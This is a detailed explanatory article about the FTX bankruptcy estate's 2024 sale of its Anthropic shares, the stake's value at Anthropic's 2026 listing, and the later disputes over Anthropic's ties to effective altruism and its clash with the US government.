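A sale would have put the shares beyond the reach of this kind of claim, because bankruptcy law allows a court to sell property "free and clear" of other people's interests in it. The contract also provided for a finding that the buyers had acted in good faith, which generally protects such a sale even if someone later wins an appeal against it. The customers would have had to claim the proceeds instead, but FTX planned to put those into a master account that all the bankrupt companies used. Once the proceeds were mixed with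 cash from other sales, the customers might not have been able to identify any of the money as theirs.

At the hearing, FTX's lawyer Andrew Dietderich said the company was selling the shares "as we are selling everything and putting the money in the bank", according to The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic*. The two sides then agreed to add wording to the order saying that any property interest someone could prove in the proceeds would attach to the selling company's interest in the master account. The customers dropped their objection, and FTX could sell.

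The compromise postponed the question of ownership. FTX gave up little by agreeing to it, since the customers still had to prove that they owned anything. In return, the customers could not lose their claim just because the shares were sold.

FTX's customers had a stronger claim to the Anthropic shares than to most of FTX's assets, because Peter Easton had told the criminal jury that customers' money paid for the full $500 million investment. FTX's user agreement also stated that customers "owned" their digital assets. But the estate's managers pointed out that this did not cover ordinary currency such as dollars, which is what Easton had traced to Anthropic. They also found no sign that FTX had ever reliably kept customers' assets apart from its own. A claim based on fraud would not have depended on the user agreement, but it would still have required deciding which customers owned which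 shares.

FTX settled the wider dispute over customers' property with a committee of non-US customers and the plaintiffs in a class action. Customers received partial priority over other creditors in the common pool of assets, but not ownership of any particular asset. That gave them much of what they could have won from the Anthropic shares. The shares sold for about 12% of the $11.2 billion in claims that FTX expected to pay, so even owning all of them would not have greatly increased what customers recovered.

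### What Anthropic could refuse

Clifton Bay sold the shares "free and clear" of creditors' claims, but it still needed Anthropic's consent to transfer them. Each buyer had to sign an agreement with both companies and accept the same restrictions that had applied to Clifton Bay. The transfer papers included Anthropic's written consent to the sale and to the buyer becoming a stockholder.

It is less certain that anyone had a right of first refusal over these shares, which would have let its holder buy them on the terms an outsider had offered. The contract lists a "Right of First Refusal and Co-Sale Agreement" of 30 January 2024 among the documents that governed Clifton Bay's investment, but that agreement's terms are not public. In start-ups, agreements with that name usually restrict sales by founders and give the company and its investors the chance to buy first. As an investor, Clifton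 Bay may have had rights under the agreement rather than been restricted by it. Anthropic was not among the 24 buyers in March.

Anthropic also benefited from the first sale. On 25 March, three days after Clifton Bay signed the contract, FTX changed its notice to the court so that it could release Anthropic from legal claims as part of the deal. The release probably removed Anthropic's remaining clawback risk, and the estate gave up little because it no longer had much reason to sue. FTX may have offered the release in return for Anthropic's help with the sale, although the filing doesn't give a reason.

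### The exclusion of Saudi Arabia

Anthropic's best-known use of its power was against Saudi Arabia. In March 2024, sources told CNBC that Anthropic was considering several sovereign wealth funds (state investment funds) as buyers but had privately ruled out the Saudis, whose main such fund is the Public Investment Fund. *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds to acquire FTX's $1 bln*, a Reuters story carried by Dunya News, repeated the report.

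Anthropic's founders made the decision, using their right to vet buyers. Ray's duty was to the creditors, so he would have had no obvious reason to turn away a rich bidder.

The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*, which also relied on CNBC, gives national security as the only reason and omits the concerns about China and human rights in CryptoSlate's account. The coverage traces back largely to one story with unnamed sources, so the exclusion is more certain than the exact reasons for it. Abu Dhabi is also a monarchy with a poor human rights record, and its state investment company was about to become the largest buyer, so human rights alone can't explain why Anthropic refused one Gulf government's money and accepted another's.

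The exclusion could have cost creditors money if the Saudi fund would have paid more than the other buyers. But no Saudi offer has become public, so there is no price to compare.

### The first sale, March 2024

Clifton Bay signed a contract on 22 March to sell 29,465,891 shares, about 66% of its holding, to 24 buyers. Each paid $30.0045 a share, or $884.1 million in total. The largest buyers were as follows, with the Ford Foundation added for comparison:

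| Buyer | Shares | Price, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| ATIC Third International Investment Company (Mubadala) | 16,664,167 | 500.0 |
| Jane Street | 3,332,833 | 100.0 |
| Fidelity funds | 1,499,775 | 45.0 |
| HOF Capital | 999,850 | 30.0 |
| Golden Arc and Iron Pine | 833,208 | 25.0 |
| Fund FG-BLU (Forge) | 833,201 | 25.0 |
| Craig Falls | 666,667 | 20.0 |
| Ford Foundation | 166,641 | 5.0 |
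| 16 others | 4,469,549 | 134.1 |

ATIC belongs to Mubadala, an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. ATIC bought well over half of the shares in this sale for within two dollars of $500 million, the amount Bankman-Fried had paid for the whole holding. Based on Clifton Bay's 7.84% stake in January, this gave Mubadala about 2.9% of Anthropic. Like Clifton Bay's shares, Mubadala's had no voting rights.

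Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's former employer, was the second-largest buyer. Six Fidelity funds, three of them Canadian, signed the contract, so ordinary savers in those funds came to own a little of Anthropic. Craig Falls was the only person listed as buying in his own name.

Many of the smaller buyers were companies set up to pool other people's money, so the number of people who put money into the sale was much larger than 24. Forge and Hiive, two marketplaces for shares in private companies, each had two such companies, and several others had "Anthropic" in their names. One of the pooling companies was named the Constitutional AI Governance Fund 2, apparently after Anthropic's method of training models with a written list of principles.

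Three buyers had charitable or social aims. The Ford Foundation bought shares through its "mission investments" department, the Nathan Cummings Foundation bought about $1 million worth, and Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, bought about $1.5 million worth. Together the three paid about $7.5 million, less than 1% of the total. None of the investors Anthropic had named in 2021 and 2022 bought shares under their own names. The FTX stake had been the largest block of effective altruist money in Anthropic, and most of its shares went to a Gulf government, a trading firm and financial investors.

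### How the price held up

Until Dorsey approved the sale, the contract allowed Clifton Bay to keep looking for buyers and to give a higher bidder shares that others had already signed for. If someone had offered $31 a share for three million shares, for example, Clifton Bay could have cut every existing buyer's allotment by about 10%, since all of them were paying the same price. It had to warn them first, and any of them could have raised their offer to keep their shares.

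Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* notes that objections to the sale were due by 1 April. Dorsey approved the sale a week later, and it closed the same day with the number of shares and the total price unchanged. This is decent evidence that $30 a share was close to what informed buyers would pay at the time, but only for buyers acceptable to Anthropic and shares with awkward terms.

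Clifton Bay sold the shares "as is" and made almost no promises about Anthropic. The buyers acknowledged that Clifton Bay might have private information, including bad news, and gave up the right to sue over it. They could sue over very little else once the sale closed. They also had to be "qualified purchasers", which for an individual usually means having at least $5 million in investments, so most of the FTX customers whose money had paid for the shares could not have bought them.

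The contract also helps to date Bankman-Fried's original investment. It lists an "M-SAFE" dated 5 October 2021 and amendments to its purchase agreement dated 4 March and 27 April 2022. A SAFE (simple agreement for future equity) is a contract in which an investor pays now and receives shares later, usually when the company next sells shares at a fixed price. So it is very probable that Bankman-Fried paid Anthropic in October 2021 and that Clifton Bay received its Series B shares around the end of April 2022, when Anthropic announced the round. This would explain why press reports date the purchase to October while prosecutors gave April.

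### The sale of the rest

FTX filed the terms for the remaining shares on 31 May 2024, again at about $30 a share, for a total of $452.2 million. The largest buyer was G Squared, a venture capital firm, which bought 4.5 million shares for $135 million, according to Patrick's *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*. BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million from Anthropic Stake Sale* (2024) reports more than 20 other buyers. Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in $450 million sale* identifies one of them as Fund FG-BLU, the Forge vehicle that had bought $25 million of shares in March.

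The number of shares can be checked against the original holding:

44,539,240 − 29,465,891 = 15,073,349 shares

15,073,349 × $30 = $452.2 million

The result matches the reported price, so Clifton Bay evidently sold all its remaining shares. The match also supports the figure of 44.5 million shares for Bankman-Fried's original purchase.

The price had not risen in the two months since the first sale. Perhaps buyers in May treated the March price as the going rate, and the managers may have preferred a quick second sale on familiar terms to a long search for a few more dollars a share.

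The dispute about ownership also resurfaced. BeInCrypto reports that some creditors objected, arguing that the shares should benefit FTX's customers. FTX's plan gave customers priority, but a customer who thought the shares had always been theirs could still resent sharing the gain.

### Adding up the two sales

The two sales together brought in

$884.1 million + $452.2 million = $1,336.3 million

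which is 2.67 times the $500 million that Bankman-Fried paid, a profit of about $836 million. Dividing the total by Clifton Bay's percentage gives the value of Anthropic that the price implied:

$1,336.3 million ÷ 0.0784 = $17.0 billion

The 7.84% figure dates from January 2024. If Anthropic issued more shares before the sales, Clifton Bay's percentage was lower by then and the implied value of Anthropic was somewhat higher.

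Two valuations of Anthropic were in the news when Dorsey approved the sale procedures. Bloomberg's *FTX Cash Pile of $6.4 Billion Set to Jump* (2024) mentions late-2023 talks at a valuation of $18.4 billion and a more recent report that the company had raised money at $15 billion. The managers' price was about 7% below the higher figure and 14% above the lower one. That was a good result by the standards of early 2024 for non-voting shares that the buyers could not freely resell.

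Some published figures for the sales are wrong. FTX's disclosure statement describes the March price as a premium of more than 267% over the original cost, but the shares sold for 267% of their cost, a premium of 167%. BeInCrypto's figure of $800 million for the two sales together is close to the profit but far below the proceeds.

Jane Street, one of the best-known buyers, bought $100 million of shares in March, about 7.5% of the estate's $1.34 billion in sales. Even if it bought again in the second sale, it can't have spent more there than G Squared's $135 million, so its purchases totaled at most $235 million.

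## What the sold shares were later worth

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, about two and a half years after the estate sold its last shares. Two days earlier, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share. The final price was $83, as Anthropic (2026) confirmed when the offering closed. The stock opened at $111.50, fell to about $97 within half an hour and finished the day at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). At that closing price, the shares that Clifton Bay Investments had sold for $1.34 billion would have been worth about $43.3 billion.

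Stan (2026) notes in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that US share indexes hit seven-month lows that day. A rising market therefore doesn't explain the price.

### Counting the shares

Estimates of the shares' value published in 2026 range from about $31 billion to $118 billion. The most reliable method multiplies the number of shares by the price per share, so it doesn't require a valuation of the whole company.

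Clifton Bay had owned 44,539,240 shares, but Anthropic split its stock before the listing. A short news item, Eastmoney's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026), reports the company's statement that on 17 September it split its Class A and Class N shares ten for one. Clifton Bay's shares were preferred stock, but when common stock like this splits, each preferred share normally converts into correspondingly more common shares. The holding would therefore have become

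44,539,240 × 10 = 445,392,400 shares

445,392,400 × $97.17 = $43.3 billion

Anyone who forgets the split gets $4.3 billion.

Other records fit a ten-for-one split. Forge lists a price of $589.01 a share for the May 2026 funding round, which valued Anthropic at $965 billion, implying about 1.64 billion shares. By November there were roughly ten times as many. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) reports from the prospectus that Anthropic would have 13.09 billion shares after the offering and might issue another 2.85 billion for stock options and awards. Anthropic sold about 1.4 billion new shares in the offering and a private sale alongside it, so only a split could explain the increase.

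### Why the published figures differ

The highest estimate comes from EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026). It multiplies the 7.84% that Clifton Bay held in January 2024 by $1.5 trillion, a valuation investors were discussing in October 2026. The article notes that the figure ignores later dilution, but dilution accounts for most of the gap between this estimate and lower ones. Anthropic's share count nearly tripled between January 2024 and May 2026, even before the split. By then, 44.5 million shares were about 2.7% of the company.

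| Method | Calculation | Result, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Old percentage, no dilution | 7.84% × $1.5 trillion | 117.6 |
| Percentage after dilution to May 2026 | 2.72% × $1.5 trillion | 40.8 |
| Share count, bottom of the price range | 445.4 million × $70 | 31.2 |
| Share count, top of the price range | 445.4 million × $78 | 34.7 |
| Share count, offering price | 445.4 million × $83 | 37.0 |
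| Share count, first-day close | 445.4 million × $97.17 | 43.3 |

The lower published figures were reasonable when they appeared. Huxiu wrote "more than $30 billion" five days before the listing, when the price range was the best guide available. The $35 billion in Grigera Naón's headline matches the top of that range.

Valuations of the whole company also differ, because people count its shares differently. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, evidently counted only existing shares. Including options and stock awards raises the valuation at the same closing price to almost $1.6 trillion. At $78 a share, Grigera Naón values the company at "roughly $1.4 trillion", while Bot Mutiny values it at only $1.24 trillion, even with options and awards included. Clifton Bay's old holding is therefore about 2.5% of the company at the first valuation or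 2.8% at the second, but at $78 a share it is worth $34.7 billion either way.

The estate could not have sold the shares for the full $43.3 billion that afternoon. Its block would have been about 40% as large as the public offering, and nearly 19 times the 23.6 million shares that existing stockholders sold in it. Early investors in a newly listed company also usually agree not to sell for several months. On the second day of trading the stock fell 9%, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. That would have cut the holding's value by about $3.9 billion, nearly three times what the estate had received for all of it.

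### Bankman-Fried's case against the sale

Sam Bankman-Fried has complained about FTX's bankruptcy managers for years, and Anthropic's rise gave him his best example. CryptoRank's *Sam Bankman-Fried Says Handing FTX to CEO John Ray Was 'Biggest Mistake'* describes a prison interview from late 2025 in which he said this. In June 2026 he insisted on his innocence to Li (2026), in *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried insists he's innocent in exclusive prison interview*. That October he spoke to *The Economist*, and Hindustan Times ran the interview in India as *Sam Bankman-Fried says he has paid his debts* (2026). A month later, speaking to the *New York Times*, he criticised the managers over the Anthropic sale.

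His complaint depends on his claim that FTX was short of cash but solvent. If that was true, the managers did not need to sell good assets at 2024 prices. They could have borrowed or waited, repaid customers in full and kept the later gains. The Anthropic shares alone would have been worth almost four times the $11.2 billion in claims that FTX expected to pay.

In March 2025 he also told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that FTX would have had $93 billion in assets by then if it had never filed for bankruptcy, Invezz (2025) reported. Very little of that could have come from Anthropic, which raised money that month at a valuation of $61.5 billion, so even an undiluted 7.84% stake would have been worth less than $5 billion. The other $88 billion would have had to come mostly from cryptocurrencies and other investments, and FTX would have had to keep them while customers were demanding billions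 of dollars within days.

CryptoRank's account makes the same charge about another sale. FTX paid nearly $300 million in 2021 for LedgerX, a crypto derivatives exchange, and Ray sold it for $50 million. The buyers included Zach Dexter, an FTX executive who had urged Bankman-Fried to step aside. Andrew Dietderich of Sullivan & Cromwell, the estate's law firm, called LedgerX a "horrible investment", although his firm had helped to arrange the purchase and billed $1.5 million for the work. That looks awkward for the lawyers, but the fall in price could just as easily mean that Bankman-Fried had overpaid, and it doesn't show whether $30 was a fair price for an Anthropic share.

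### What the managers could have known in 2024

The main evidence for the managers' reasons is what they told the court at the time. They were selling to repay people whose money had been stuck since November 2022, and their price was within the range of valuations then reported in the press. More than 40 buyers paid that price across the two sales, some after studying the company, and none drove it higher. If the later rise had been foreseeable, at least one of these professional investors would have had reason to offer $35 a share.

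Keeping the shares would have meant leaving about a tenth of the estate in one private company. Anthropic was spending heavily, and its main rivals were much richer. The shares carried no votes and could not be transferred without the company's consent. If they had lost value, the estate would have had to explain to customers why it had put their money at risk again.

If FTX had kept the shares, its creditors would also have carried most of the risk of a loss without a clear right to the gains. FTX owed them fixed amounts plus interest, so their claims would have stayed the same even if the shares had risen thirtyfold. That is a good reason for a manager who works for creditors to sell, even when the expected return looks attractive.

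Delaying repayment would have added interest, but the gain on the shares would have easily covered it. FTX's repayment plan set interest at 9% a year, or about $120 million a year on the $1.34 billion from the Anthropic shares. A $30 share therefore had to reach roughly $38 by November 2026 to keep up, and it reached the equivalent of $971.70. Interest didn't fully compensate customers for delay, because some needed the money for rent, debts or their own businesses, and some had already sold their claims to investment funds at a discount.

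The need for cash is the weakest part of the managers' case. FTX began paying customers under the plan only in February 2025, eight months or more after the two sales, so the estate could have held the shares through the rest of 2024 without delaying any payments. Anthropic's valuation more than tripled between the sales and March 2025. New shares would have diluted the estate's holding, but it would still have been worth considerably more. However, creditors were about to vote on the plan in 2024 and needed to know how much they would get, and holding cash instead of shares made that forecast much more reliable.

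The second sale is harder to defend than the first. By the end of May 2024, the managers expected to have about $12.8 billion to pay $11.2 billion in claims. They could have kept the remaining third of the shares instead of selling it for $452 million and still repaid every original claim, with somewhat less left for interest. That third would have been worth $14.6 billion at the first-day close, more than all the claims combined.

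Even so, "too soon" is mostly a judgement from hindsight. The managers sold at the going price, and they had already waited once, in 2023, and gained by it. In May 2024 it was reasonable to sell the shares, and it would also have been reasonable to keep some. The decision turned out to be extraordinarily expensive, as Bankman-Fried says, but that doesn't show that the managers made it badly. His own record with other people's money is also a poor argument for taking the risk of keeping the shares.

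### What customers got back

Most customers recovered more dollars than FTX had owed them on the day it failed. Li puts the recovery at roughly 118%. The extra 18% is interest, at 9% a year for two years. The estate had paid out nearly $8 billion by late September 2025, according to CryptoRank.

Many customers were still angry, because the 118% applied to prices from November 2022, when the crypto market was close to its lowest point in years and FTX's own collapse was pushing it down. A customer with one bitcoin on the exchange had a claim for about $16,900, so 118% came to about $19,900. When the first payments went out in February 2025, a bitcoin cost more than $90,000, so the customer could buy back less than a quarter of one.

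Customers who had kept dollars at FTX did much better. They got their money back with interest, and their main loss was going more than two years without it. A customer whose coin had fallen since 2022 might even have done better with a claim than by keeping the coin. Customers who were "repaid in full" therefore had very different outcomes, and Bankman-Fried's statement that he has paid his debts is true only if a debt in bitcoin counts as a debt of its 2022 dollar value.

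Bankruptcy law values every claim as of the same date because a failed company's creditors share a limited pool of assets, and raising the value of one claim leaves less for the others. If FTX had repaid bitcoin holders at 2025 prices, the money would have come partly from customers who had held dollars. FTX also couldn't return the coins themselves, because it had only a small part of the bitcoin shown in its customers' accounts.

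A surplus from Anthropic could in principle have closed this gap, though the money might not have gone to customers. Spread evenly over $11.2 billion of claims, $43.3 billion would have given a customer with a $10,000 claim nearly $39,000 more.

### Who would have received the surplus

In an ordinary bankruptcy, creditors are paid first, and they can collect interest if the company has enough money. Lower-ranking claims such as government penalties come next, and the owners get whatever remains. Creditors don't usually get a bonus when the estate's investments do well.

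Bankman-Fried owned most of Clifton Bay, so he would have received most of any surplus from the Anthropic shares if the ownership records had been followed strictly. FTX's plan pooled the whole group's assets, which might have given the exchange's outside shareholders an argument for part of the money.

He would almost certainly not have kept the surplus. He owed the government $11.02 billion under the forfeiture order, and prosecutors could also have tried to seize the shares themselves as property bought with stolen deposits. The government can pass forfeited property on to victims, so some of the surplus might have reached customers that way. But such payments normally compensate people for what they lost at the time of the crime, so they could have revived the dispute over 2022 prices.

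Customers would also have had far more reason to fight over who owned the shares. The compromises they accepted in 2024 made sense when $1.34 billion was at stake, but $43 billion would have given the customers, the shareholders, the government and Bankman-Fried reason to litigate for years. Some of the money would have gone to their lawyers, and customers might still have been waiting for the rest when Anthropic went public.

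### What the buyers gained

Everyone who bought from the estate paid about $30 a share, or $3 after the split. At the first-day close each dollar had become about $32.40:

| Buyer | Paid, in millions of dollars | Value at $97.17 a share, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| Mubadala, through ATIC | 500 | 16.2 |
| G Squared | 135 | 4.4 |
| Jane Street (March sale only) | 100 | 3.2 |
| DAMAC | 50 | 1.6 |
| Fidelity funds | 45 | 1.5 |
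| Craig Falls | 20 | 0.6 |
| Ford Foundation | 5 | 0.2 |

The buyers may no longer own all the shares valued here. Some could have sold part of their holdings privately before the listing, as investors in successful start-ups often do. People who bought through pooled vehicles also usually owe the vehicle's manager fees and a cut of the profit, so their own gains would be smaller.

Jane Street's 3.3 million shares from the March sale were worth about $3.2 billion at the close. If the firm spent the most it could have across both sales, $235 million, its shares would have been worth about $7.6 billion in total. Grigera Naón overstates its gain by saying it spent the full $1.34 billion, which would give it the entire windfall.

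The most widely repeated story is that of Hussain Sajwani, founder of the Dubai property company DAMAC, who told CNBC the day after the listing that his Anthropic stake was worth around $3 billion. Gulf News reports that his chief investment officer called him at 11:30 one night in 2024, with only a couple of hours left to bid for FTX's shares, and that DAMAC bought about 1.67 million of them for $50 million. No buyer in the March contract paid that amount, so DAMAC probably bought in the second sale.

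After the split, DAMAC had about 16.7 million shares from the estate, worth $1.62 billion at the first-day close. The $50 million purchase can't have become $3 billion at these prices, because the shares would need to trade at $180 each.

Sajwani's stake reached $3 billion because he kept buying shares. Gulf News reports that he has added to the stake in every funding round since, although the article's subheading attributes the whole $3 billion to the original $50 million. He hasn't disclosed his total investment. If he had bought all his additional shares in the May 2026 round, at $58.90 each after the split, he would have spent roughly $840 million to reach $3 billion at the first-day close. Shares from earlier rounds would have cost him less.

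*Forbes* values Sajwani's holding at $1.9 billion, a lower estimate that Gulf News also quotes. It traces nearly three-quarters of that to the FTX estate, and the rest is in a fund run by the venture firm Lightspeed. This fits the share count well, since 16.7 million shares were worth a little under $1.5 billion after the second day's fall. Sajwani may own other shares that *Forbes* doesn't know about, but $1.9 billion is the better-supported figure until DAMAC publishes its holding.

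## How Anthropic and its critics describe its ties to effective altruism

FTX's bankruptcy managers had sold the last of their Anthropic shares by the summer of 2024, but Anthropic's critics still bring up Sam Bankman-Fried. The company's leaders have played down their links to effective altruism since FTX collapsed. Some people in and around the movement now complain instead that Anthropic has left its old allies behind.

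### What the founders said before FTX failed

Dario Amodei was interested in effective altruism before the movement had a name. His sister Daniela said on a podcast that he was "a very early GiveWell fan", from about 2007 or 2008, when the charity evaluator was new. He later wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog and was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to give away part of one's income. He also shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, while advising Open Philanthropy on technical questions. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (burner2, 2025), an anonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists these details, most of which are easy to check.

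Daniela Amodei made her clearest statement in 2017, the year she married Karnofsky. On their wedding page, which another forum member quoted, the couple wrote that they were "both excited about effective altruism". They asked guests to donate to charities that GiveWell recommended instead of buying presents.

The Amodeis were evidently comfortable with the term "effective altruist" in those years. They were speaking for themselves, though, and a company doesn't become an effective altruist organisation because its founders give to charity.

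### Silence after the collapse

Anthropic is not known to have made any public statement about FTX in November 2022, although it had far more at stake than any other AI organisation that had taken Bankman-Fried's money. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a newsletter item from December 2022, cites a *New York Times* report that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. If that total includes Anthropic's $500 million, the other organisations together had received or been promised little more than $30 million.

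Anthropic declined to comment when Semafor reported in June 2023 that bankers were preparing to sell the FTX estate's stake in the company. This was probably prudent, because the stake was large and the estate could still sue.

Anthropic was still associated with FTX a year after the bankruptcy. CoinDesk's *FTX-Backed Anthropic’s CEO Declined OpenAI's Merger Offer* (2023) named FTX in its headline, although FTX played no part in the story. CoinDesk covers crypto, so many of its readers would have known FTX better than Anthropic.

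OpenAI's board had just dismissed Sam Altman, and many people in the industry blamed effective altruism for that too. In the comments on burner2's post, forum member Neel Nanda wrote that Bankman-Fried and Altman's dismissal had both given the movement a bad name in Silicon Valley's AI companies, though he thinks the story about OpenAI is false. An AI executive who avoided the label after 2023 may therefore have had reasons other than Bankman-Fried.

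Dario Amodei gave his fullest known explanation only in 2025, in a Big Technology profile, where he described the red flags that had led him to keep Bankman-Fried off the board. The profile dates the early investments to a time "when the movement and company were close", suggesting that they no longer were.

### The remarks to *Wired*

In a March 2025 *Wired* article about Anthropic, Daniela Amodei said she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and didn't identify with the terminology. Her impression was that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee who works on Claude's character, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that the movement was "not a theme of the organization or anything".

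burner2 called it dishonest to suggest that there were no strong ties. The post did not ask Anthropic to adopt the label. Its author would have been satisfied with an admission that the movement's principles motivate many people at the company, and worried that leaders who were evasive about something so easy to check might be less honest when more was at stake.

Some of Daniela Amodei's three statements are weaker than others. She may well no longer identify with the term, and nobody else can say otherwise. Her claim not to be an expert is hard to take seriously, since her husband co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, unless she was comparing herself with him. Calling the term outdated was the oddest of the three, because the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism was then a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A reader who knew only the *Wired* quotations would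 have got the wrong idea of the company.

An Anthropic employee who replied to the post partly agreed with it. The employee identified as an effective altruist, knew many colleagues who did, and called the company "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company", though much less so than the movement's own organisations. The employee said the quotations, taken alone, gave "a pretty misleading picture", but also sympathised with anyone whose old statements were being searched by a journalist for the most damaging line.

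Some forum members thought it was unfair to quote the wedding page as evidence. Others answered that the criticism was only of a public statement by Daniela Amodei that didn't match her private life, and that the public has a legitimate interest in the beliefs of people who run a leading AI company.

Ben West, another member, was more concerned about how the distancing affected the movement. He argued that if organisations take money and staff from effective altruism without acknowledging the benefit, people will put too little into it. Marcus Abramovitch thought that this kind of caution after FTX had done much of the damage to the movement's reputation. People who stopped using the label avoided some awkward questions, but they left the public with fewer respectable examples to set against Bankman-Fried.

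Daniela Amodei has since described her position better, comparing it to sharing some of a political ideology without having a political affiliation. She now acknowledges that the ideas overlap, though her description is still quite different from what was on the wedding page.

### Belief, employment, marriage and money

Most lists of Anthropic's ties to the movement mix several kinds of connection, which makes the total look more impressive than the parts. These are the best-documented examples:

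| Kind of tie | Examples |
|---|---|
| Belief | Dario Amodei and Amanda Askell were among the first 70 people to sign the Giving What We Can pledge |
| Employment | Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith, both formerly of Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic's staff in 2025 |
| Marriage | Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, and Askell was once married to William MacAskill, a founder of the movement |
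| Money | Bankman-Fried, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn bought shares in 2021 and 2022 |

The marriages are the weakest evidence about what Anthropic does. Askell's former husband helped to start effective altruism, but her own pledge is much better evidence of her views than his career is. Daniela Amodei's marriage matters mainly because her husband, Karnofsky, now works at the company. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic hired him that January to help with its safety strategy, without announcing it. A spokesperson confirmed the appointment after Karnofsky updated his LinkedIn profile.

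Hiring people from the movement brings its ideas closer to Anthropic's product. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained that he would help design Claude's character and the constitution that describes it. He had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019 and led a team that investigated how soon powerful AI might arrive and how badly it could go. He showed the post to both organisations before publishing it, so by then Anthropic was not trying to hide this kind of connection.

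Shared beliefs probably explain more of the company's behaviour than any other tie, though they are the hardest to measure. A Vox Media article describes Anthropic's outlook as "heavily informed" by effective altruism, which seems right. But people can hold such beliefs without joining the movement, and an employee who worries about AI catastrophes may have got the idea elsewhere.

Some of the ties have also weakened. In March 2025 the Long-Term Benefit Trust had three trustees with clear links to the movement: Zach Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism; Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director at GiveWell; and Kanika Bahl, whose charity GiveWell had long supported. By October 2026 the trust had four trustees, and only one, a global health executive, could have been from this group.

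Moskovitz also distanced himself somewhat from Anthropic in a statement to the *New York Times*. The newspaper's article from the day of the listing, quoted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, reports that he had served as a non-voting board observer. He had worried on social media that Anthropic and AI in general were moving too fast for society to control.

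### "Regulatory capture"

The political attacks started with Anthropic's views on regulation. In 2025 the company opposed a plan in President Trump's main budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. It also supported SB 53, a California law that makes large AI developers publish their safety protocols. According to 404 Media, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, accused Anthropic of trying to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California".

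Sacks also accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting the government to write or enforce rules in a company's favour. Nvidia had made a similar accusation earlier that year, after Amodei called for limits on chip exports to China that would have reduced Nvidia's sales. Neither accusation depends on where Anthropic got its first funding.

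Dario Amodei replied to critics in the administration in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was no more politically biased than its competitors, citing a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that rated Anthropic's main model less biased than most. He also said that the company and the administration wanted the same things. In December, Daniela Amodei answered the charge of fear-mongering at a *Wired* event. *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* reports that she expected talking openly about AI's dangers to help the business.

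Dario Amodei had spoken more bluntly to Big Technology that summer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". He was also angry at being taken for a "doomer" who wants to slow everything down, because his father had died of an illness that became largely curable within four years. He said Anthropic wants other companies to copy its safety practices, which would make little sense if it wanted to be the only company building AI.

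### Effective altruism in the Pentagon dispute

On 27 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that military contractors could no longer do business with it. In his statement, he accused the company of trying to strong-arm the military while "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" (Peacock, 2026, *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*).

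The dispute was about a contract. Hegseth wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic responded on the contract in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), writing that it had asked for two exceptions, for the mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and that months of negotiation had failed. A person with no interest in effective altruism could easily object to both uses.

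Other officials attacked Amodei personally. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the Pentagon's top research official called him "a liar" with "a God-complex". It also notes that Trump announced a government-wide ban on Anthropic's tools, which it considers legally dubious. Elon Musk joined in two days after Hegseth's announcement. After a commentator posted a long thread about his unease with Anthropic, Musk agreed that the company and its chief executive gave off "Sam Bankman-Fried vibes", according to *Musk Believes Anthropic Has SBF Vibes* (2026). Musk owns a competing AI company, and a comparison based on "vibes" is weak evidence.

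Kahn (2026), in *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government*, gives a simpler explanation for the hostility, which is that Amodei had not courted Trump as other technology executives had. That fits the order of events better than a late discovery of who had invested in 2022, since Bankman-Fried's role had been public for nearly four years.

### The "godfather" column

Critics used FTX's investment in Anthropic as a political argument in September 2026. On September 17, a group called the Innovation Council circulated a claim that Amodei was copying Bankman-Fried's tactics to gain a "regulatory monopoly", and pointed out that Bankman-Fried had led Anthropic's $580 million round. The next day, the conservative site HotAir published Strom (2026), *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*. Strom argues that Anthropic and the groups that support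 its policies are a "clan" with the same friends, beliefs and financial interests. Part of the argument comes from an article in the British magazine *Spiked*, Orlowski (2026), *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots*, which traced Claude's constitution to effective altruism's "ultra-utilitarian" agenda.

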